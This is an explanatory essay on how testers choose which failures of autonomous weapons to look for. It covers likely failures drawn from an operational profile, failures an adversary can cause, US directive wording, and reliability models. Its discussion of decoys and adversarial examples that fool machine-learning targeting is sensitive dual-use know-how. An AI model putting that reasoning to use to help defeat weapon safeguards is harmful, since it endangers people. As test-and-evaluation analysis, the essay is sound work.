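# Testing autonomous weapons for likely failures or for failures an adversary can cause

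## Two ways to decide which failures to look for

The US military essentially defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack a target without further action by an operator. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), this includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they need no further input to select and attack. The definition depends on the operator's role, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and a technically simple weapon can meet it. A missile that steers itself to a target a soldier has picked is only semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* distinguishes the two categories by whether the weapon itself selects the target.

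A December 2025 draft from the United Nations expert group on these weapons, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), similarly describes a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 128 states agreed on a text in September 2026 and that countries already develop and use such weapons. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's timetable for it.

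Removing the operator makes testing harder. With an ordinary weapon, a trained person notices bad light or a target that looks wrong, and adjusts. In an autonomous weapon, software has to do this, and testers have to find out how well it does so across a very wide range of conditions.

### Why testers cannot try everything

A scenario is one combination of conditions that a test could present, such as the weather, the terrain, the targets, the enemy's actions and the state of the weapon itself. The set of all such combinations, the *scenario space*, grows very fast as factors are added. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten weather factors alone, including temperature, humidity, sun angle and visibility. With only five settings per factor, the weather by itself yields nearly ten million combinations. Adding four terrain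 factors with five settings each brings the total to more than six billion, without counting vehicles, bystanders or enemies. A test centre that ran a million simulated missions a day would need more than sixteen years to get through them. The guidebook estimates that the whole range of conditions yields billions to trillions of combinations.

Engineers often avoid this problem by testing a few points and calculating the rest. They can do this for a wing because they have a physical model of how air flows over it. A machine-learning component may have no such model, so good results in two scenarios guarantee little about a third between them.

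Testers therefore do much of their work in simulation. Live trials take a long time, and test ranges can run very few of them (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017, *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*). A simulator can run the weapon's actual software with simulated weather and opponents, sometimes faster than real time, and can include encounters too dangerous to stage on a range.

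Simulation is still a poor substitute for field tests in some respects. A simulator contains only the fog, sensor noise and enemy behaviour that somebody wrote into it, and the Department of Defense's guidebook recommends using simulation alongside live tests and warns against using it to replace them. Simulation can also lose its speed advantage. Mullins and colleagues observe that a simulated mission may last several hours, and if the weapon's software cannot run faster than real time, testers get few runs from the simulator too.

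A single flaw usually causes many failures, which makes the task less hopeless. Software that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in low sun will probably do so at many sun angles and distances. A *failure region* is a connected or related set of scenarios like these, in which the system fails and one fix would remove the failures. Testers need to try only one scenario in the region to learn that it exists, but the flaw will remain even if the system passes a hundred thousand tests outside it.

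### Searching, and knowing when to stop

Testers can spread their runs evenly across the possible scenarios, pick scenarios at random, or use earlier results to choose the next one, which is called *adaptive failure search*. Mullins and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built an early tool for adaptive search, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool. In one demonstration, a simulated underwater vehicle had to cross a two-kilometre area to a waypoint and then reach a recovery point before its battery ran out. The area contained three square obstacles, each 400 metres on a side. Only their positions varied, so six numbers described each scenario.

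The tool ran some scenarios and fitted a statistical model to the results. For any untried layout of obstacles, the model predicted how the vehicle would perform and how uncertain that prediction was. The tool then chose further runs based on both how steeply the predicted performance changed around a layout and how uncertain the prediction was there. It updated the model after each new result before choosing again. Layouts where performance changes steeply are worth finding because a small shift of one obstacle can turn a successful mission into a lost vehicle. Test designers can then use those layouts in live trials at the range. Mullins's dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, describes naval test facilities using the tool to find what triggers unsafe behaviour in underwater vehicles.

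Although the tool's name includes the word "adversarial", the demonstration had no opponent trying to defeat the vehicle, only obstacles placed by the search. An adaptive search uses earlier test results to choose new tests, and testers can use it to look for different kinds of failure. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a search for many distinct failures within a fixed number of tests, with a preference for realistic scenarios. A tester could instead limit the same kind of search to scenarios that an enemy has the means to create.

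Testers also need a *stopping rule*, a condition set in advance for ending the search and accepting what remains. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998), a mathematical study of software testing, treats the stopping rule as half of any systematic method and the rule for choosing tests as the other half. The simplest stopping rule is to stop when the money runs out. *SimFusion* (2026), a method for testing automated driving systems, breeds new scenarios from the most dangerous ones so far until it has used up the testing budget, then returns the failures it has found. This rule is easy to apply, but using up the budget provides no evidence about how many failure regions are left.

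### Likely failures and failures an enemy can cause

Suppose testers have money for a thousand more runs, and the weapon almost certainly still has flaws nobody has seen. They have to decide which of these they most want to find.

Testers may look for the failures most likely to occur in use. To do this, they need an *operational profile*, a probability distribution over scenarios that describes how often they expect each one, such as missions at night, over towns or under jamming. An undiscovered failure region, meaning a set of scenarios in which the weapon fails, then matters in proportion to its probability under the profile. Testers do not need to know where these regions are, because drawing test scenarios at random from the profile tends to reveal the common failures first.

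Frankl and colleagues argue that a tester who looks for defects may find many that would almost never show up in operation, repair each one, and deliver a program hardly more reliable than before. Tests drawn from the profile instead direct repairs to the failures that users would meet most often. They also give an estimate of the reliability achieved, which looking for defects does not. Both benefits depend on the profile representing real use, as Frankl and colleagues say.

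For a weapon, that condition is hard to meet. The Department of Defense's guidebook acknowledges that there are no data on how US adversaries would behave in a future war. Those adversaries also actively conceal their plans and mislead observers about them. Even with better intelligence, the pattern of use can change because of the weapon's own weaknesses. An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent who observes the system and changes behaviour to make it fail. Some odd grouping of heated barrels might be rare only because nobody has had a reason to build it, but it will stop being rare if such an opponent discovers that it draws the weapon away from its target.

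This is the argument for ranking unseen failure regions by whether an enemy could cause them, however seldom they would arise by chance. US policy already partly reflects it, since *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires confidence that such weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries". The argument is strongest for weapons that rely on machine learning. According to the guidebook, small but clever changes to the input can easily deceive machine-learning components, so these weapons may well have failure regions that make up a tiny share of normal use but that an enemy could exploit with little effort.

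A search for failures an enemy can cause is narrower than the search for defects that Frankl and colleagues compared with testing from the profile. Their model has no opponent, and the tester looks wherever bugs seem probable. A tester worried about an enemy would ignore many real bugs because nobody outside the weapon could trigger them.

That neglect is one drawback, because a weapon that resists every trick can still hit the wrong vehicle on a foggy evening with no enemy nearby. The tester must also guess what the enemy knows and can do, and the guidebook warns that assumptions about adversary behaviour may not match real threats. The enemy may never discover the weakness, or may know of it and prefer to shoot the weapon down.

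Defenders of the operational profile can reply that enemy action is part of use, so the profile should include decoys as well as fog, each with a probability. This works in principle, but the probability of decoys is hard to estimate because it depends on which weaknesses the weapon has, whether the enemy learns of them, and which ones the testers have already repaired. Frequencies from last year's exercises give very little information about these things. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on whether anyone can estimate an enemy's choices well enough to rank failures by them. If nobody can, it may be wiser to assume that the enemy will do the most damaging thing it can.

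### What an enemy can arrange

*Adversarial reachability* is whether an adversary with stated knowledge, means and control over conditions can bring about a scenario in a given region of the scenario space. Without a definition like this, every failure in the space would count as within the adversary's reach. The tester has to write down the adversary's knowledge, means and control first, because the answer depends on them.

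An army under attack controls much of what a weapon's sensors receive. It can set out decoys, jam radio links, cover its vehicles, change its tactics or drive among civilian traffic, but it does not control the height of the sun, most of the weather, or the order in which two processors inside the weapon exchange messages. Official documents do not always separate the causes of failure an adversary controls from those it doesn't. The 2012 version of the US directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists malfunctions and coding errors alongside jamming, decoys and spoofing (sending false signals).

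Some conditions are only partly under an enemy's control. An enemy cannot make fog, but smoke may have much the same effect on a camera, and vehicles can wait for fog before they move. Whether a region is reachable also depends on the particular enemy. The 2012 list includes enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain. An opponent who had got into the weapon's software that way might be able to trigger an internal timing fault at will, but a soldier with a jammer could not.

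### An invented example: three failure regions

The following example and its numbers are invented. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives on it. An army flies this type of munition on 10,000 missions, and its testers have left three failure regions undiscovered. The *failure rate* q of a region is the probability that a scenario drawn from the operational profile falls in it.

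| Region | Where the munition fails | Failure rate (q) | Can the enemy bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A common mix of dusk and fog | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| B | An odd arrangement of decoys | 1 in 10 million | Yes, cheaply |
| C | A rare timing fault inside the munition | 1 in a million | No |

A failure in any of the three does the same harm, such as a strike on a civilian vehicle. Real failures differ in severity, but treating the harm as equal limits the comparison to how likely each failure is and whether an adversary can cause it. Frankl and colleagues simplify in the same way when they measure a bug's importance only by how much it contributes to unreliability.

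The entries in the last column depend on assumptions about this enemy. It can't produce the mix of dusk and fog, and it can't steer missions into those conditions because the army that owns the munition chooses when to launch. It has no access to the munition's software, and nothing it does on the ground affects the timing fault. It does have decoys and plenty of time to move them.

The figure of one in 10 million for region B estimates how often the arrangement would occur if the enemy placed its decoys without knowing the arrangement's effect. It does not measure how often an enemy would build the arrangement after seeing a munition dive at the wrong object.

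Ranking the failures by likelihood in expected use puts A first, C second and B last, with B ten thousand times rarer than A. Ranking them by reachability leaves only B on the list. Testers who could look for only one failure would choose A under the first ranking and B under the second.

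## What official rules and test guidance require

An American tester choosing between regions A and B in that example would look first to DoD Directive 3000.09. It sets the rules for US weapons with autonomous functions, including semi-autonomous weapons, but doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. The Department of Defense issued the first version in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. Neither version ranks likely failures above failures an enemy can cause, or the reverse. But differences in their wording affect which enemy a tester has to prepare for and how sure the tester has to be.

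### The 2012 and 2023 texts

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required testing and training to "ensure" that a weapon would function as anticipated in "realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The 2023 version keeps that phrase but limits the adversaries to those "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and it replaces "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence".

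This sentence covers both aims of testing. An operational profile is an attempt to describe realistic environments, and adaptive adversaries are the main reason to look beyond it. One test team could comply by flying the munition on typical missions with a few soldiers playing the enemy, and another by giving specialists a month to find a way to defeat it. The first team would be more likely to encounter the dusk and fog of region A, and the second would be more likely to find the decoys of region B.

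The requirement covers training and tactics as well as tests, but training and tactics help more with some failures than with others. If testers learn that the munition fails in dusk and fog, the army can order crews not to launch in those conditions. Both versions of the directive also require commanders to use a weapon in a way consistent with its testing. Ordering crews when not to launch does little about decoys, because the enemy decides where to put them.

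A weapon must also be robust. In 2012 this meant minimising failures that could lead to loss of control or to an unintended engagement (a strike on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit). The Department of Defense's 2023 text refers more broadly to minimising "the probability and consequences of failures". The glossary still counts enemy actions such as decoys among the causes of failure, so that probability includes failures an enemy brings about. The directive gives no method for estimating how likely those are. A tester who overlooks them might take the 2023 text as an instruction to rank failures by likelihood, which would put region A first.

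### How far the new words limit the enemy

Tests need some limit on what the adversary can do. Taken literally, the 2012 phrase covers an enemy with a full copy of the weapon's software and unlimited time to study it, and probably no weapon would pass a test against that enemy. The 2023 wording lets testers leave out countermeasures that no real opponent could carry out.

The 2023 glossary does not define "realistic", "practicable" or "adaptive", although it defines basic terms such as "operator". In ordinary English, a practicable countermeasure is one the enemy can take, and a realistic one is perhaps one it might plausibly try. Applying either word to a particular countermeasure requires assumptions about what the enemy can spend, what it knows and how long it has.

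Cost is the simplest of these. The directive sets no price above which a countermeasure stops being practicable. If the decoys needed to defeat one munition cost more than the munition itself, an enemy would not use them to protect an ordinary truck but might use them to protect its headquarters.

The enemy's knowledge and time matter even more, as region B shows. In the invented example, an enemy that places its decoys blindly has one chance in 10 million of producing the arrangement that fools the munition. A front-line unit trying ten arrangements a day would need about 2,700 years on average to find it. If the enemy captured a munition, copied its software and ran a million simulated arrangements a day, even a blind search would take about ten days on average, and a search that learned from its earlier results could well be faster. The arrangement is equally cheap to build in both cases.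 A tester can reasonably leave region B out if they assume the first enemy but has to look for it if they assume the second, and can claim to have followed the directive either way.

The text also does not specify the date for which testers should assess the enemy's capabilities. A countermeasure may be impracticable when a weapon enters service but easy ten years later, once the enemy has recovered enough wreckage.

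Testers may not know what to count as a failure, even when everybody would agree that a countermeasure is realistic. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Scattering takes almost no effort and requires no knowledge of the drones' software. The directive's definition of a "specific target group" does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. Testers cannot score the result of such a scenario until somebody decides what the swarm should do.

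### What counts as sufficient confidence

The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" brings the policy closer to what testing can do. A test programme can give grounds for believing that a weapon will always function as anticipated, but it cannot ensure this because there are billions of possible scenarios.

Those grounds are easier to express for likely failures. If testers draw scenarios at random from an operational profile and see no failures, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated level of confidence. An enemy does not choose scenarios at random, so that limit does not apply to failures an enemy causes. Confidence against an enemy has to rest on other evidence, such as how skilled the people who tried to defeat the weapon were and how long they had. The directive does not distinguish between these two kinds of confidence or set a level for either.

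The 2023 directive is also inconsistent about the standard. The limit to realistic and practicable countermeasures appears only in its policy section. Section 3 of the Department of Defense's 2023 text, which deals specifically with testing, asks for "sufficient confidence" in a paragraph on monitoring but opens with the older standard:

| Text | What testing must do | Which adversaries |
|---|---|---|
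| 2012 directive, policy and testing sections | "ensure" | "adaptive adversaries" |
| 2023 directive, policy section | "provide sufficient confidence" | "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| 2023 directive, opening of testing section | "ensure" | "adaptive adversaries" |

The difference may be left over from the earlier version, or the drafters may have meant the testing section as shorthand for the fuller statement. Either way, a tester who started with Section 3 would find a harder task than one who started with the policy.

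### Specific duties for testers

Section 3 requires testers to run repeated cyber tests to check that the weapon can survive attacks on its software and networks. This is the most clearly adversarial activity on the section's list. Testers must also check that any AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the test is only as demanding as those requirements. If the requirements don't mention decoys, the AI could pass without being tested against any. Another part of the 2023 directive reduces this risk by requiring the armed services to design AI that can withstand adversarial attacks and false signals. The 2012 version had no such requirement.

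The 2023 directive also requires weapons to follow the department's ethical principles for AI, which tend to favour testing on the operational profile. The "Reliable" principle requires AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested within them. This suits region A, but an enemy has good reason to draw a weapon into situations its designers never defined. Testers also cannot assume that programmes follow the principles closely. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always adhere closely to the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects it surveyed included work on target recognition and on seeing through camouflage.

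Several of the 2023 provisions make sense only if testers will miss some failures. Before the military fields a new autonomous weapon that needs high-level approval, senior officials must verify that engineers have shown in tests that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. The services must collect data after a weapon's first operational tests and retest its software after changing it. They must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.

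Quick repair is valuable for both kinds of failure, but the army would discover them differently. In the invented example, region A would cause about ten failures over the 10,000 missions, probably spread out over time, and the army might notice the pattern after two or three. Region B would probably cause none until the enemy discovered it. The enemy could then use the decoys on every mission or save them for a major attack. Faster reprogramming would shorten the time the enemy could exploit the weakness, but it would not prevent the first losses.

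The Department of Defense's 2023 text also requires most new autonomous weapons to have approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval if the expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside what the officials approved, or if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. The 2012 directive did not list changes that require new approval. Applying the countermeasures rule requires a record of which countermeasures the officials had in mind the first time, and that record would be a good starting point for deciding which failures an enemy can cause.

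The rule has a gap because it covers only modified weapons. If only the enemy changes, the duty to monitor applies instead, which may lead to more tests but does not require a new approval. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the approvals. The testing duties in Section 3 would remain, but the senior officials would not have to verify the results before the weapon reached the field.

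### When testers may stop

The directive requires test plans to establish a weapon's reliability and effectiveness to a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference. A weapon that could destroy a building should therefore be tested more than one that could disable a radio. The directive does not specify when testing can stop.

The 2023 glossary adds that minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A weapon that avoids unintended engagements by never firing would not meet this definition. Testers may therefore stop while some risk remains, but the glossary does not state how much is acceptable.

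The Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", a task the 2012 version did not include. A reliability threshold would be useful for likely failures, since testers could compare it with the results of random tests. It would be less useful for failures an enemy can cause. A comparable threshold for those might be the number of weeks a skilled team with a captured weapon must try and fail to defeat it. The directive does not call for such a threshold, and it does not specify what share of the testing budget should go to each kind of failure.

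### The 2026 order for a new directive

The 2023 wording may change. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 directed the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. In late July Just Security described the update as still pending, and in mid-August the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 text. (The administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) As of early December 2026 there was no sign of a newer public text, though an unreleased one may exist, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures" will remain.

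The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI in national security to be both reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", which is close to what testing from an operational profile measures. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. The robustness requirement goes further than the ethical principle that confines testing to defined uses. If the new directive adopted it, testers would have to test beyond the expected pattern of use.

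They still might not look for region B. The definition of robustness refers to a variety of circumstances but does not mention an opponent who selects the worst of them. A munition could perform well in thousands of unusual situations and still fail against one arrangement of decoys. Because decoys are an ordinary part of war, that arrangement falls within the intended conditions, though it is very rare.

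Another passage in the memorandum is far stricter. Agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. Read literally, this would rule out region B, because an enemy with the right decoys can degrade the munition at will. It would also rule out nearly every weapon, since an enemy can usually jam a weapon or shoot it down. The passage is probably aimed mainly at suppliers who could switch off or alter their software, because it lists contract clauses as one way to comply and also covers unapproved changes to a system. But the new directive has to be consistent with the passage, so the drafters will have to decide how much of it applies to an enemy on the battlefield.

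More detailed instructions may come from a separate order in the same memorandum. The White House gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. These could in principle set out how to divide testing effort between likely failures and failures an enemy can cause. However, the order allows classified versions and requires publication only "where appropriate". One argument for secrecy is that a public list of the countermeasures testers try would also show an enemy which ones they leave out.

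CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets is now part of the weapon, and that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon should include it. Testers would then have more places to look for enemy interference. For example, an opponent could feed false information to a distant sensor that helps choose targets, without tampering with the munition itself.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work "against adaptive adversaries". The passage that the association quotes does not limit those adversaries to realistic and practicable countermeasures, so it resembles the 2012 standard more than the 2023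 policy. If Congress passed it in that form, the law would require testers to consider a broader range of countermeasures than the 2023 policy does. The office might also have less money for this work, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The same draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Over several years, this could let testers measure how often common problems like region A occur instead of estimating it. The record would have no entries for region B until an enemy had used the decoys.

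## Mathematical models of testing by likelihood of use

Testers could use a central record of failures to learn how often known problems occur in use. Frankl and colleagues use such frequencies in a 1998 model that compares tests drawn from the operational profile with a search for suspected defects on the same budget. They call the search "debug testing", but "targeted testing" is a plainer name.

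Earlier studies mostly compared testing methods by their chance of finding at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues compare them by *delivered reliability*, which depends on how often the system still fails in use after engineers repair everything the tests found.

### The parts of the model

The profile Q gives each possible input a probability. For a weapon, an input can be a whole mission. Every input leads to success or failure, so the system's failure probability is the sum of Q over the inputs that lead to failure. If that sum is 0.001, the chance of flying N missions without a failure is 0.999^N, or about 37% for 1,000 missions.

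Frankl and colleagues avoid the word "fault" because programmers can fix the same failure with countless different code changes, and nobody can say which change marks the real fault. They therefore define a failure region by its repair, which must not cause new failures. If engineers retrain the munition's software on pictures taken in dusk and fog, the failures that disappear make up region A, though a different repair might have removed a different set.

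Each region has a failure rate, q, as before. It also has a *detection rate*, d, which is the probability that one targeted test falls in the region. When testers draw tests from the profile, d equals q.

The model assumes that regions do not overlap, that testers notice every failure, and that each failure leads to a complete repair. Complete repair is the least realistic assumption for a weapon that relies on machine learning. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) points out that engineers cannot find the place where a neural network went wrong and correct it. They have to retrain the network, which may fix the failures in only part of a region or create new ones elsewhere.

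### One failure region

Suppose the system has a single failure region and the testers run T independent tests. Each targeted test misses the region with probability 1 − d, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − d)^T. If any test hits the region, engineers repair it and the failure probability falls to zero. If every test misses, it stays at q. The expected failure probability after targeted testing is therefore

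q(1 − d)^T

and after the same number of tests from the profile it is

q(1 − q)^T.

The two expressions differ only in the chance of missing the region, so targeted testing gives the better result only if d is greater than q.

Region A has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 tests from the profile, the expected failure probability falls from 0.001 to about 0.00037. Testers who rightly suspected poor visibility might hit the region with one test in 100, so 1,000 tests would almost certainly find it. If they wrongly suspected sandstorms and hit region A with only one test in 10,000, the expected failure probability after 1,000 tests would still be about 0.0009.

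Tests can also differ in cost. Suppose the budget buys either T_D targeted tests or T_R tests from the profile. When q and d are small, targeted testing is better if

d × T_D > q × T_R.

A targeted test that costs ten times as much must be more than ten times as likely to hit the region to be the better choice. A cost gap that large could easily occur with weapons, since a computer can draw simulated missions from a profile overnight, while specialists may need days to design and stage one decoy trial. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, Pizza and Strigini (1998) count easier automation among the main advantages of testing from the profile.

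Either condition is hard to use because nobody knows d beforehand, since it depends on where the undiscovered defect lies. Frankl and colleagues advise against trusting testers' own opinion of their skill, and suggest that large organisations measure that skill by comparing their results with those of testing from the profile. Even a good record is an average over earlier systems, and the system under test may have unusual defects.

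Pizza and Strigini therefore look at the spread of results as well as the average. In their hypothetical example, one method leaves an average failure rate of 0.01, but 4% of programs remain above a limit of 0.025. A second method leaves a worse average, 0.015, but fewer than one program in 1,000 remains above the limit. An army buying a single type of munition might sensibly choose the second method. When they account for this spread, Pizza and Strigini find stronger arguments for testing from the profile than earlier studies did.

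### Several failure regions

If there are several regions, each with its own q and d, the expected failure probability is the sum of q(1 − d)^T over all regions. Targeted testing is certain to be better if d exceeds q in every region. Otherwise the result depends on which regions the testers find, and the number they find can be very misleading.

Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and repairing defects while the system hardly improves. In an invented example that fits this description, a system has one serious region with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 100 trivial regions with a failure rate of 1 in 10 million each. A targeted test has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting any given region.

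| | Average number of regions repaired | Expected failures per 100,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 0 | 101 |
| After 1,000 targeted tests | 9.6 | 91 |
| After 1,000 tests from the profile | 0.6 | 38 |

The targeted testers repair about 15 times as many regions, but the system they deliver fails more than twice as often.

The choice can also depend on whether the army wants a good average or needs to meet a fixed standard. In one of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program fails on 1.5% of uses. One large region accounts for 1 percentage point of this, and five small regions for 0.1 points each. Testers have six tests to bring the failure probability down to 1% or less. Targeted testers run one test in each of six areas, with a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. They find at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9%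 for testers who draw from the profile. But targeted testers reach the 1% target only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8%, because reaching it requires finding either the large region or all five small ones. The average failure probability after targeted testing is still slightly lower, at 1.24% compared with 1.44%.

Which method works better also depends on the number of tests. In another example with 20 regions, the targeted testers are good at finding the most serious one but very poor at finding the rest. After 400 tests, targeted testing delivers the more reliable program, with an expected failure probability of 0.00226, compared with 0.00250 for testing from the profile. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, testing from the profile has reduced the probability to 0.0007, while with targeted testing it is still 0.0019. Testers could in principle switch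 methods partway through, but the best time to switch depends on the regions they have not found.

Frankl and colleagues also calculate how to divide a fixed chance of finding a failure among the regions. A tester with one test should put all of that chance on the region with the highest failure rate. As the number of tests grows, the best division becomes more even, because testing has probably already removed the common regions and more of the remaining risk comes from rare ones.

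### Very reliable systems

Testing from the profile works poorly once failures are very rare. Suppose engineers have repaired region A, and the remaining regions, B and C, have a combined failure rate of 1.1 in a million. Testers drawing from the profile would need about 630,000 tests for an even chance of seeing at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues conclude that for systems this reliable, only targeted testing offers some hope of further improvement.

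A tester who deliberately disturbs the order of messages inside the munition might raise each test's chance of detecting region C, the timing fault, to 1 in 1,000. A thousand such tests would find the fault about 63% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a thousand drawn from the profile. But the tester would first have to suspect a timing fault. Frankl and colleagues warn that targeted tests on a very reliable system may find nothing, or may find only failures so rare that repairing them is worthless.

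Targeted testing also cannot demonstrate that a system is this reliable. The lower the failure rate, the more tests drawn from the profile are needed to demonstrate it, until there are too many for anyone to run.

This exception gives testers a reason to look for rare failures, but no reason to look for B before C. Both are too rare for the profile to reveal, and C is ten times as likely to occur as B.

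### Operational adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a classifier mislabel it, though a person would still see the same object. Researchers have many methods for finding such inputs, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) that simply finding as many as possible wastes the testing budget. They propose looking for *operational adversarial examples*, which have a relatively high chance of occurring in future use. An example can look natural without meeting this standard. A realistic picture of a truck in snow, for instance, matters little when testing a munition that an army will use only in a desert.

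Zhao and colleagues support this with a 1984 study of IBM software by E. N. Adams, in which about a third of the bugs would each take some 5,000 years of ordinary running to appear. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) adds that the study covered nine large products. Zhao calculates that removing 100 bugs that each cause a failure every 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one bug that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many.

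The 5,000 years is running time, so it is less reassuring for a product with many copies. If 1,000 copies ran continuously, each of these bugs would appear somewhere about once every five years. The five-year bug would appear 200 times a year, so it would still be 1,000 times as frequent.

Drawing inputs only from the profile finds few failures, so Zhao and colleagues combine the profile with targeted search. Testers would learn the profile, then choose starting images that are both common in use and likely to lead to failures. They would alter each image slightly, in the directions that most increase the classifier's error, while keeping it natural. Engineers would then retrain the classifier on the failures and estimate its reliability, repeating the cycle until the estimate met the requirement.

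That 2021 paper set out a plan. Huang, Zhao and colleagues built and tested a version of the search in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022). Two co-authors were from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their software compresses each image into a few numbers and estimates how common images like it are. It also predicts, without running tests, how fragile the classifier is near that image. The software multiplies the two figures and starts its search from the images with the highest products.

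Huang and colleagues report that this approach found adversarial examples that were less noticeable than those found by existing methods, and that retraining the classifier on them improved its overall robustness more. Their measure of overall robustness gives more weight to common kinds of image, so it favours a search that concentrates on those. This is a reasonable way to measure reliability in ordinary use, but the measure would barely increase after the repair of a rare weakness that an attacker could exploit.

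### How testers build a profile

All these calculations depend on a believable profile. Wiesbrock shows why with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, where the ratio of dogs to cats is about three to four, the accuracy in use would be 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by weighting the cat and dog results to match the real ratio.

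For more complicated settings, Wiesbrock proposes a procedure and demonstrates it on automatic trains. The procedure starts with a structured list of everything that can occur in the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For a train, the list includes types of track, signals, weather and vehicles on crossing roads. Each item has properties, and each property has a few classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind.

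The modeller next records how often each class occurs, regardless of the other properties. Weather services can supply the frequency of strong wind or fog, and railway institutes the mix of line types. The modeller then adds the connections between properties. These can be strict, such as no snow in hot weather, or loose, such as temperatures tending to rise towards midday, and the modeller can set how loose they are. Software combines the frequencies and connections into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each property depend on the properties that influence it.

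Testers can then draw scenarios from the network. Each draw first gives a general description, such as a fast train on a line with gentle curves. The software turns this into exact values, for example by picking 87 km/h from a "fast" range of 50 to 150 km/h.

The connections can greatly affect a failure rate. Suppose 2% of a munition's missions take place at dusk and 2% meet fog. Fog is more common in the morning and evening than at midday, so suppose also that 5% of dusk missions meet fog. Dusk and fog then coincide on 1 mission in 1,000, which is the failure rate of region A. A tester who treated them as unrelated would expect only 4 missions in 10,000, an underestimate of 60%.

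Choosing the classes is harder. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing them until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a class, though he concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. For example, a munition's profile might have a class for "decoys present", which would contain a vast number of arrangements of decoys, and the munition might fail in only one of them.

A related method shows how much the profile can affect a reliability estimate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the failure rate in each, and weight it by how often inputs fall there. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the failure rate averaged 10.7% across the cells they examined before weighting and 3.7% after. In a simpler two-dimensional example,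 weighting raised the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the classifier made its mistakes where inputs were most common.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can examine them all for real images. Zhao and colleagues suggest examining the most common cells until they cover, say, 99% of use. In the remaining cells, testers can assume either that the system always fails or that it fails at the average rate of the examined cells. If they assume the average, an unusual arrangement of decoys could go unnoticed in the unexamined 1%.

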